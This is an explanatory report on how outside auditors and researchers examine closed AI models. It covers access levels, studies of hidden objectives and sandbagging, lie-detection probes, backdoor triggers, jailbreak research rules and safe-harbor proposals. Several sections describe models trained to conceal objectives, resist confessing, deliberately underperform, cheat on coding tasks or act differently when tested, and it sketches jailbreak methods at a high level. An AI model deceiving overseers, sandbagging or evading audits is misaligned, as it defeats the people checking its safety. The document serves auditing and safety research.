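An auditor with only an API also can't check a model's explanations. Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects a woman and gives a gap in her employment as the reason. That explanation is another output of the model, and Casper and colleagues cite research showing that language models' explanations often don't match how the models reached their decisions. The auditor can remove the gap and resubmit the application, but such tests can also mislead people about what caused a decision.

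The developer can also influence what the auditor sees. If it knows the test questions, it can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Companies have nonetheless defended testing from the outside. In 2021, Google told the EU that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

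An auditor who has the weights can calculate how small changes to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to search for a prompt that makes the model fail. An auditor with only API access can partly use this method by building a prompt against an open-weight model and then trying it on the closed one. Researchers developed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way.

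Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Through an API, an auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With access to the activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict whether the user said they were liberal or conservative. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

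Casper and colleagues mostly describe what each kind of access makes possible, and much of their evidence comes from image classifiers and small models. They don't measure how often auditors with more access reach better conclusions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* also makes a good case that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs. Queries are easy to repeat, work on any model and show how the actual system behaves, which no document can show. It is harder to establish how much an auditor gains from access beyond that minimum.

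### When the dangerous inputs are rare

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) proves how wrong an auditor can be when a model misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs. One example is a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow. A customer in a snowy region would encounter snow on almost every trip.

Let ε be the share of triggers among the auditor's test questions and δ their larger share in real use. An auditor who draws *m* questions at random misses every trigger with probability (1 − ε)*ᵐ*. When that happens, a safe model and an unsafe one give the same answers. Srivastava shows that, in the worst case, any method of estimating the risk in real use will be wrong by an average of at least

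(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)*ᵐ*,

where *L* is the difference in average harm between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose triggers make up one in 100,000 test questions but one in ten real requests, and the model always causes harm on a trigger and never otherwise. After 10,000 questions, the auditor has a 90% chance of having seen no triggers. If the true risk could be either zero or 10%, the auditor's estimate of it will then be off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average. The auditor would need about 300,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger.

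Real auditors follow up on odd answers instead of drawing every question at random. Srivastava's bound for such auditors depends on ε instead of δ, which makes it negligible in this example. To show that they can also miss a large risk, Srivastava assumes a trigger that only someone with a secret key can produce. This assumption fits a deliberately planted backdoor better than an ordinary flaw.

Srivastava also proves that an auditor with white-box access can estimate the risk from a manageable number of samples. But unlike the others, this auditor has both a reasonably accurate detector that reads the trigger from the model's internals and samples of real use. A company could provide samples of real use by sharing anonymised logs, without giving the auditor access to the model's internals.

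### Four teams and a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to write whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even when users wouldn't want it. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who knew nothing about the objective investigated the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which had only API access, did not.

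The result shows that a competent team can miss something through an API that others find with more access. It is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Even if access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would be a one-in-four chance that it was the team with the API. The teams may also have differed in skill. And since the successful teams had both the weights and the training data, it is unclear which mattered more.

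People can't play the game again once they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, examine its internals and search its training data found the objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the figure to 42%. Interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to winning, so a company that gave auditors full white-box access but no training data would withhold one of the most useful resources. However, Anthropic developed the agents on the same game, so they might do worse on a new one.

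A much larger experiment found less benefit from access to model internals. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In each investigation, it made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

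| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion: the model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling: the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling: the agent chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering: the agent alters activations to make the model more truthful | 22.3% |

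Text completion, user sampling and prefilling are black-box tools, since the agent sees only text. The agent did better with them than with chat alone only when a second AI model wrote a varied set of prompts for it. Ordinary customers of a closed model often can't use these tools, because many chat APIs force every conversation into turns. A developer could offer the tools to auditors without revealing any of the model's internals.

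Honesty steering, which requires access to a model's internals, made the auditing agent less successful. It caused models to confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on false leads. Other white-box tools helped with the models that were easiest to audit. On average, the five white-box tools raised the success rate on those models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models with the strongest training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. On the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

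One hidden behaviour was to praise the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the agent discover this. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the favouritism in almost every run. Another hidden behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one model, the agent's successes rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 when it could see which concepts were active inside the model, and to 15 when it could use text completion.

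These results measure how well one small AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses its tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes saw the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, so a skilled person might learn more from the same internals. None of the tools searched training data, which had been so useful in the earlier game. The experiment therefore undermines the assumption that an auditor with access to internals will automatically find more, but it doesn't show that internals are useless.

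Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage when a model may be hiding an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which some models deliberately did badly on tests. The auditors couldn't reliably tell these models from harmless ones, and prompting was especially weak against models that imitated a less capable system. But when the auditors trained the models on a single correct answer to a test question, every model that had been holding back showed its full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so this method is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it was hiding something. Measuring ability is most of what an auditor needs when checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

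### Trading access for more queries

If a company refuses to share internals, an auditor might compensate with more queries or more computing power. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured this trade-off in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They simulated the auditor with a small neural network they call a probe. Unlike the probes companies use to monitor activations, it sometimes receives only outputs. They trained it on examples with known answers and tested it on new ones.

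Goyal and colleagues varied the auditor's access to the model, the number of queries and the size of the probe, which stood in for the auditor's computing power. Access began with the model's output, then added its internal scores and its hidden layers, which are the successive stages of calculation between input and output. The probe received these layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran every combination of the three resources 64 times with different random choices and mapped which combinations did equally well. If a probe with little access and many queries matches one with more access and fewer queries, an auditor can use more queries to make up for limited access.

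#### Measuring a fairness gap

In one task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on invented data. They rewarded or penalised the gap between groups during training, so that some classifiers treated the groups very differently and others treated them almost alike. The probe received each classifier's answers to between 4 and 100 queries.

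With medium-sized and large probes, increasing the number of queries from the fewest to the most reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the gap runs from 0 to 1. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe also helped, mainly when it had many queries to learn from.

To measure a gap in approval rates between groups, an auditor mainly needs enough of the model's outputs. Suppose a lender's model approves 62% of men and 50% of women. With 50 applications from each group, the auditor's estimate of this 12-point gap has a standard error of about 10 points, so the auditor could easily miss the gap. With 5,000 from each, the standard error falls to about one point. The auditor could do this through an API, if the lender allowed enough requests and the test applications resembled real ones.

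#### Catching falsified responses

Another task tested whether the probe could catch a dishonest developer. The probe sent a query to one of 1,500 small classifiers, and the developer returned either the real response or, secretly, the classifier's response to a different input. The developer chose an input that reversed the classifier's decision but kept its confidence about the same, so that the false response looked normal.

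Goyal and colleagues scored the probe with AUROC, a common measure of how well a detector separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that the detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen false response than to a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

With only the classifier's decision, the probe scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or how many queries it made. A bare "yes" contains no sign of which application it belongs to. On average, access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first layer, which is closest to the input, added 0.05, for an average score of about 0.69. This is better than guessing but far from reliable. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, especially when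 the probe could see more of the internals.

In this experiment the developer lies about the input but honestly reports the activations that the false input produced. A real developer that controls the server could also invent the activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest that faking many layers consistently is harder than flipping one answer, which seems right, but they didn't test a developer that tried to fake them. Text from a chatbot carries far more information than a yes or no, so the score of 0.50 doesn't mean that an API auditor could never catch a false reply from a language model.

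#### Detecting lies

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers took conversations in which a user asks whether a statement is true from an existing collection. In some, a system prompt instructs the model to deceive the user. A reply counts as a lie if the model gets the statement wrong with this instruction but answers correctly without it. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

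The table gives AUROC scores averaged over the models. The upper-left score is the score beside it minus the reported gain.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Using one hidden layer and 100 transcripts worked slightly better than using 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Almost all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. If these results hold for other models, a company could give auditors most of what they need for this task by sharing one layer's activations, which would reveal much less than the full weights.

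Using only the text of the replies, the best probes scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral's model. Mistral's was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for a lack of access to hidden layers. An access rule that suits one model may therefore require too little or too much access to another.

Even a detector with a score of 0.98 can be wrong about most of the replies it flags when lies are rare. Such a detector might catch 90% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. If one reply in 1,000 is a lie, out of a million replies it would flag 900 lies and almost 50,000 honest replies, so fewer than 2% of the flagged replies would be lies.

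The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. In one kind, a model denies knowing something because the user said they want to cause harm. In another, it picks a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions, and in a third, it contradicts its established description of itself. With full access and all the transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind to 0.67. On one new kind, the probes for two models did no better than chance, and deeper access made the results worse.

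Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may have learned to spot traces of the instruction to deceive instead of dishonesty itself. That would be a serious problem in a real audit, where the auditor is looking for lies that nobody asked for. A developer can collect thousands of examples by telling a model to lie, but training on more of them can make the probes more specialised without making them more useful to the auditor.

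The maps of trade-offs also overstate how well a real auditor's probes would do, because each point shows the best of 64 runs on the test data, and a real auditor wouldn't know which run was best. If the scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 64 would be almost 0.05 above the average, so small differences on the maps deserve little weight. But a better-designed probe might score higher with the same resources, so a low score doesn't prove that the task is impossible at that level of access.

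None of the experiments involved a leading closed model. The fairness and falsification tasks used tiny classifiers with five inputs, and the lie detection task used open-weight models and staged conversations. The exact number of queries that a given level of access can replace is unlikely to be the same for leading closed models. The general pattern has a more solid basis, because a fairness gap can be measured from outputs, while the signs of a convincing false response are mostly inside the model.

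### Model access, information and time

"Black-box access" can mean a customer's account or a much more generous arrangement. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator's position in three parts: access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines these into three access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

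| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries before release, a helpful-only version, versions saved during training, raw reasoning, and the ability to switch classifiers off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, sampling settings, word probabilities and the classifiers' responses | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any goal, and the classifiers themselves |
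| Information | System prompt, tools, topics in the training data, safeguards, and statements about the company's own tests | Detailed test methods and the settings used to run the model | A detailed breakdown of the training data, full test reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | The largest jumps, or release decisions that depend on the results |

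The levels are a response to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define it in technical detail. The Code says 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In a week, evaluators can run tests they already have but have little time to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

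Even the lowest level of access gives an evaluator much more than a customer gets. A helpful-only model and the raw reasoning both count as black-box access here, because the evaluator still sees only text, not weights or activations. Both can change what an evaluator concludes. If a model scores 5% on questions about dangerous biology, a customer can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is refusing to share it. An evaluator could put the same questions to the helpful-only version, and a score of 70% would show that the model has the knowledge and was refusing to share it.

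Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on an evaluator's own data as grey-box, while Casper and colleagues classify fine-tuning as white-box. An audit report should therefore list the actions available to the auditor and not rely on a label.

Deeper access can partly make up for a short deadline. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities may not need to sample thousands of answers. But many white-box tools take longer to set up, so a week of access to them may be of little use. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one part of an evaluator's access can fully replace another. Even with the complete training data and the behaviour specification, an evaluator might miss a backdoor that would be easier to find in the model's internals. Goyal and colleagues found more scope for substitution, but mainly between queries and access, and only for some tasks.

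### Matching access to the question

How much access an audit needs depends on what the auditor wants to establish. The table lists the access that would give an auditor a reasonable chance of answering nine common questions.

| Audit question | What the auditor needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the product treat two groups differently? | An API and many queries | The outputs contain the answer |
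| Can a user get past the safeguards? | An API to prove that they can; switchable classifiers and internals for a more thorough search | Failed attacks may only mean that the auditor missed the right one |
| What could the model do without its refusals? | A helpful-only version, or fine-tuning | Refusals hide ability |
| Is the model underperforming on purpose? | Fine-tuning | A model can convincingly imitate a weaker one |
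| Does the model have a hidden objective? | Raw reasoning, control over the format of prompts, internals and training data | No single tool is reliable |
| Did the developer return the model's real response? | Internals, or a trusted copy of the model | A well-chosen false response looks normal |
| Did the company train on illegal or copyrighted material? | Training data and records of where it came from | The model may never reproduce the material |
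| How often do people misuse the product? | Logs of real use | Test prompts don't show what users ask for |
| Did the company follow its own safety policy? | Internal documents and staff interviews | The model contains no record of the decision |

Several of these questions are about the training data or the company's testing, not the model's internals. Casper and colleagues describe researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Testing the finished models might never have revealed it. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the published report with the original test records and talk to the people who ran the tests.

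Documents can also improve tests that use only queries. Models sometimes recognise a test and may behave differently, so auditors try to make their prompts resemble real work. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor the system prompts, tool descriptions and code that developers use in practice. The score for how hard its conversations were to tell from real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models' rate of cheating on coding tasks didn't change significantly, but an auditor without those materials could not have checked whether it would.

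Logs record what the system did when nobody was testing it. An auditor can also use them to find which requests are common in real use and test those more heavily, which addresses the mismatch in Srivastava's proof. But whoever searches the logs may mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one, and the company may not have kept the relevant conversations.

An auditor with deep access still needs an API, because the company might, by mistake or on purpose, provide a model that differs from the one its customers use. Even a complete examination of the weights might then describe a model that no customer has used. With an ordinary customer account, the auditor could use Gao, Liang and Guestrin's statistical test to compare the public product with the model under audit. Filters and system prompts would have to match for the comparison to be fair, and the test might miss a small difference.

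## On what terms can independent researchers use closed models?

Anyone in a supported country can open a paid account with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and start testing a model the same day. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study of six developers supported by the Mozilla Foundation, found that much of the outside research on closed models happens this way. These researchers accept the same terms as every other customer, and those terms forbid some of the tests that safety research depends on.

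OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", but permit "research, software development, model evaluation and benchmarking" within certain limits. The policies don't define safety testing, so it is hard to tell where permitted evaluation ends. A researcher who asks a model 500 questions about drug doses and counts the dangerous mistakes is evaluating the model, but is also testing its safety without a request from OpenAI.

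Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is narrower. It forbids customers to bypass the product's restrictions, for example by jailbreaking the model, "without prior authorization from Anthropic". Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* similarly forbids "manipulating the model to contravene our policies". Google says it may make exceptions on scientific or educational grounds, but researchers can't be sure before running an experiment that they will get one.

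These rules still allow plenty of research. A linguist can study a model's grammar, and an economist can check whether it gives men and women different salary advice. The rules mainly affect people who try to make a model misbehave, although only such attempts can prove that its safeguards fail. OpenAI also forbids trying to get around its safeguards and extract protected reasoning. Repeating the August 2026 work that recovered hidden reasoning traces would probably break that rule today, even though the researchers reported what they found.

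### Suspensions and appeals

OpenAI looks for violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and human reviewers, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). Anthropic may warn customers, slow down their requests, or suspend or close their accounts. It says a blocked request doesn't by itself mean the customer has broken the rules.

Anthropic acts when the share of an organisation's prompts that break its rules reaches a certain level. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* also advises large research groups to share a single organisation account. If a lab sends 10,000 ordinary requests and one student adds 1,000 jailbreak attempts, 9% of the lab's traffic will look like abuse, and everyone else in the lab could lose access because of the student's experiment.

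Google notifies users when it confirms a violation. After repeated violations, it may restrict their use of its AI products or their whole Google account, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Someone who keeps years of email and documents in that account could lose access to those as well as to Gemini.

All three companies accept appeals. In its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, OpenAI tells researchers who think they lost an account because of their work to appeal through the help centre, like any other customer. In 2024, Harrington and Vermeulen recommended a fast track for researchers' appeals, but none of the three companies promises one in its policies. A slow appeal can end a project if the company retires the model in the meantime.

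In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and 22 colleagues reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts used for public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, closed several paid accounts without a refund after their owners tested whether it would reproduce copyrighted material. Harrington and Vermeulen thought suspensions were fairly rare overall. But a count of suspensions doesn't include people who read the terms and decided not to run their tests, and this deterrent effect may be larger.

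### Research access programmes

Harrington and Vermeulen's 2024 tables list research access programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere, but none at Google, which now has one. The table below gives the terms of four current programmes. The Google entry combines Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* with a fuller copy from June on Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that archives software documentation.

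| Programme | Who may apply | What they get | How applicants are chosen | How long it lasts | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Researcher Access Program | Researchers at academic or other research organisations, and nonprofits that do research | Up to $1,000 in API credits | OpenAI reviews proposals every three months | 12 months | Papers are welcome, but OpenAI may act on findings about security or misuse |
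| Anthropic External Researcher Access Program | AI safety and alignment researchers | Usually $1,000 in API credits | Anthropic reviews applications monthly and doesn't explain rejections | No period stated | None stated |
| Anthropic AI for Science | Scientists in academia and nonprofits | API credits | Anthropic scores applications monthly and checks them for biological risks | No period stated | None stated |
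| Google Gemini Academic Program | Academic staff, researchers and PhD students | API credits and higher rate limits | Google reviews applications monthly | Google can withdraw access at its discretion | None stated |

These programmes offer little beyond a cheaper ordinary account. Anthropic's safety programme excludes fine-tuning and non-public models, and its members must still follow the Usage Policy. OpenAI's credits work on any of its public models, so researchers can fine-tune a model or see its word probabilities only if paying customers can. No programme in the table offers a version of the model with reduced safeguards.

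A grant of $1,000 pays for a modest study. Suppose a model costs $25 per million output tokens and uses 4,000 tokens per answer, including hidden reasoning. Each answer then costs 10 cents, and the grant buys 10,000 of them. A researcher could run a 200-question test ten times on each of two dates for $400. A good chance of catching the rare trigger in Srivastava's example would require 300,000 questions, which would cost $30,000.

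A researcher who applies to OpenAI just after the September review has to wait until December for the next one, then roughly another four to six weeks for the credits. Researchers can pay for their own access in the meantime, but these programmes exist largely for people who can't afford to.

Companies are more generous to scientists who use their models to study other subjects than to those who study the models themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI offered 100,000 researchers free access to its leading models and tools. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026) says the offer is limited to selected academic institutions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026), the program started with 10,000 people and is part of a $250 million initiative to support science. A chemist who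 uses ChatGPT to plan experiments may well find something valuable and is unlikely to damage OpenAI's reputation.

Anthropic once donated credits to a US government pilot programme for AI research and reserved them for ten researchers working on climate change. Harrington and Vermeulen note that research on Claude itself was out of scope. OpenAI's contribution to the same pilot included $1 million for work on AI safety, evaluations and social effects, so the restriction wasn't a general rule.

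#### Conditions on data and publication

OpenAI (2025) asks applicants to read its publication policy before they apply. The *Sharing & publication policy* welcomes papers about the API, including ones about weaknesses and bias, and asks researchers to report safety or security problems immediately. If a paper concerns security or misuse, OpenAI may take "appropriate actions to protect our users". This could just mean fixing the flaw, but the wording is vague enough to worry an author, and OpenAI doesn't promise to leave the author's account open.

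Google sets a stricter limit on some unfinished products. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* let customers test a preview product but not disclose its output to third parties without Google's written consent. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, when customers use them through its enterprise platform. A researcher who tests a preview product that isn't exempt could be unable to publish its answers, which readers need to check the scoring.

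Under the terms of its science programme, Anthropic may train its models on everything that researchers send or receive using the programme's credits, and this licence never expires (Anthropic, 2026). A biologist who used the credits to try out a new set of test questions would be giving Anthropic the questions meant to test its models.

#### Permission to break the rules

Anthropic offers two routes for people who want to study jailbreaks. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to request an exemption for their account. Others can apply to the company's Model Safety Bug Bounty Program, which rewards people for finding ways past the safeguards.

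Both routes are useful, but they suit some researchers much better than others. A critic of the company is less likely to have a friend on its staff. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues had the impression that knowing an OpenAI employee helped people get into its programmes. A bug bounty is open to people without such contacts, but the company decides which flaws it covers. It may pay well for a jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon but have no interest in a study of how its model talks to lonely teenagers.

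### Vetted access to dangerous abilities

Some people need a model to do things that its safeguards normally block. If a security engineer asks for a working exploit to test her own bank's systems, a filter can't distinguish her request from a criminal's. Customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can therefore apply for "adjusted safeguards" through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program.

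Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are again the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable has strong safeguards on hacking and biology and is available to everyone. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

OpenAI's closest equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which it introduced in February 2026. Security professionals verify their identity, and OpenAI then lets them do defensive work that its safeguards might otherwise interrupt. For other subjects, OpenAI may grant "specific partners" exceptions to its usage policies. It considers who the partner is, what they want to do and how they would prevent harm. Each exception covers only that partner and that use.

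These tiers are meant for people who want to use a dangerous ability rather than study the model. A verified engineer may ask Claude to find flaws in a bank's software, but that doesn't authorise her to investigate how an unverified customer could trick Claude into doing the same. A psychologist who wants to study how persuasively a model could lie has no obvious tier to apply for, because the verification programmes cover hacking and biology.

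A researcher with access to both Fable and Mythos could compare their scores on hacking tasks, much as an evaluator compares a model with its helpful-only version, to see which tasks Fable's safeguards fail to block. Anthropic could let more researchers make this comparison by giving a few university groups that study safeguards access to both models.

### The government limits of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government also began to decide who could use new models. President Trump signed an executive order that month creating a framework for officials to examine the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. The order described participation as voluntary, but *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that what followed was much less voluntary.

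Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the administration barred foreign nationals from using them over cybersecurity concerns. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. On 26 June the government let it offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of "cyber defenders and infrastructure providers", while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed unavailable. The same day, OpenAI announced that only customers approved by the administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. There were about 20 such customers, and OpenAI didn't name them.

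The restrictions were temporary. Anthropic's models were back by the end of July after a suspension of several weeks, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers.

While the restrictions lasted, Fable was offline and independent researchers couldn't test the models at the centre of the argument. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks that other public models didn't also pose. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer, so an outside test would have been more convincing. Without one, the officials who thought Fable dangerous also didn't have to respond to independent evidence.

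A bar on foreign nationals is particularly hard on universities, because more than half of the people who earn computer science doctorates in the United States are there on temporary visas. If Anthropic had reopened Fable to Americans only, many research groups would have had to keep some of their own members from using the model, and researchers in Britain or Germany would have had no access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that officials were choosing who got access "company by company", without a legal basis or oversight. There were no published criteria that an excluded researcher could try to meet.

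### The safe harbor proposal

In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbor, a promise by companies not to sue or suspend people who test their models in good faith under stated rules. More than 350 researchers and advocates eventually signed an open letter supporting it. In a summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, several of the proposers divide the safe harbor into two promises.

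Under the legal promise, a company wouldn't take researchers to court over good-faith testing, and under the technical promise, it wouldn't close or restrict their accounts for it. Both would cover any kind of flaw, including harmful output that the terms of service now forbid people to elicit. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect other people's privacy, avoid harming users or disrupting the service, and responsibly report what they find.

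Suppose a researcher suspects that a model will explain how to make a bomb if the request is in Zulu. She confirms it on her own account, tells the company and gives it time to fix the problem before she publishes. Under the proposal, the company could not sue her or suspend her account for the forbidden prompts. If she sold the technique instead, she would lose this protection.

Many companies already make promises like this to security researchers who look for ordinary software flaws. At the time of the proposal, however, Anthropic and Meta reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Such a promise gives little protection to someone whose findings make the company look bad. Longpre and colleagues therefore wanted independent people to review applications for research access, or at least to review suspensions that researchers considered unfair.

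#### How real is the legal risk?

Two American laws cause most of the concern. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and allows companies to sue. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that people entitled to use a database don't break this law merely by using the database for an improper purpose. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that someone who gets forbidden output by typing prompts into their own account has arguably only broken a contract. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research under the act, but a study of a model's racial bias or bad medical advice may not qualify as security research.

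No court has settled how either law applies to jailbreaking, but companies sometimes accuse users of hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss part of the case and alleged that the newspaper had hacked its products to get the evidence. A university's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to approve jailbreaking research after that. Still, most researchers are much more likely to have their accounts suspended than to be sued, and a company can suspend an account without going to court.

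#### The request for a copyright exemption

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from Section 1201, and security researchers have won one. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would let people bypass technical protections on generative AI models to study bias. Supporters later broadened the request to include other research on whether models are trustworthy.

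The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, rejected the request in October 2024. The Copyright Office had recognised the value of the research but concluded that the main obstacles lay outside copyright law. If a company closes a researcher's account or limits the number of prompts, a copyright exemption doesn't restore access. This reasoning is hard to fault, and it suggests that the technical half of the safe harbor matters more than the legal half. The next round of decisions is due in 2027.

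#### What companies have adopted

OpenAI responded to an early draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbor for security researchers to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if researchers disclosed flaws properly, but it made no explicit legal promise.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025), by some of the same researchers, reported that none of the seven developers they had studied offered comprehensive protection. The underlying study dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it is weak evidence about any particular company today.

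Little seems to have changed under the current terms. Anthropic will authorise some jailbreaking, but it chooses whom to authorise and makes no promises to researchers who test without authorisation and report afterwards. OpenAI's position is now less clear. In 2024 it promised to protect academic safety research, but its November 2026 policies forbid unsolicited safety testing and don't mention an exception for academics. A cautious researcher would want written confirmation before relying on the 2024 promise.

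### Attackers posing as researchers

Companies worry that a safe harbor would also protect criminals. A researcher testing whether a model will write ransomware sends the same prompts as someone who wants ransomware, and anyone can claim to be a researcher. The existing terms let a company close a suspicious account quickly without proving what its owner intended.

Longpre and colleagues answer that the company could judge people by what they do after finding a flaw. Researchers report it and can explain their work, whereas attackers keep a working jailbreak to themselves. The company could still enforce its rules against anyone who broke the law or failed to disclose what they found. They also point out that strict terms deter honest people far more than criminals, who can ignore the rules and open another account.

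Judging people afterwards works well if the harm is small or reversible. If a supposed researcher gets a model to produce racist jokes and never reports it, the company can close the account and little is lost. Checking applicants in advance makes much more sense for subjects where the model's instructions could help someone start an epidemic, because the company might otherwise discover its mistake only after the person had the instructions.

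Even careful advance checks could admit as many attackers as researchers if attackers greatly outnumber researchers. Suppose that in one month 1,000 accounts send prompts that look like attacks, only 10 of them belong to researchers, and all 1,000 apply for an exemption. A reviewer who approves 90% of the researchers and 1% of the attackers would admit nine researchers and about ten attackers. This is close to a worst case, because applicants would have to give a real name and an institution that could vouch for them, which most attackers would rather not do. But the risk is a good reason to keep the filters on the most dangerous subjects even for approved researchers, unless they have a specific need and work under supervision.

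Companies have already tried supervised access once on a large scale. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere let 2,244 people attack their models on secure laptops. The organisers had a process for reporting flaws, and the companies set up the accounts so that inappropriate prompts wouldn't lead to bans. The event shows that companies can allow testing without allowing misuse when they control the setting. But it was short and the models were much less dangerous than today's, so it doesn't prove that similar access to Mythos would be safe.

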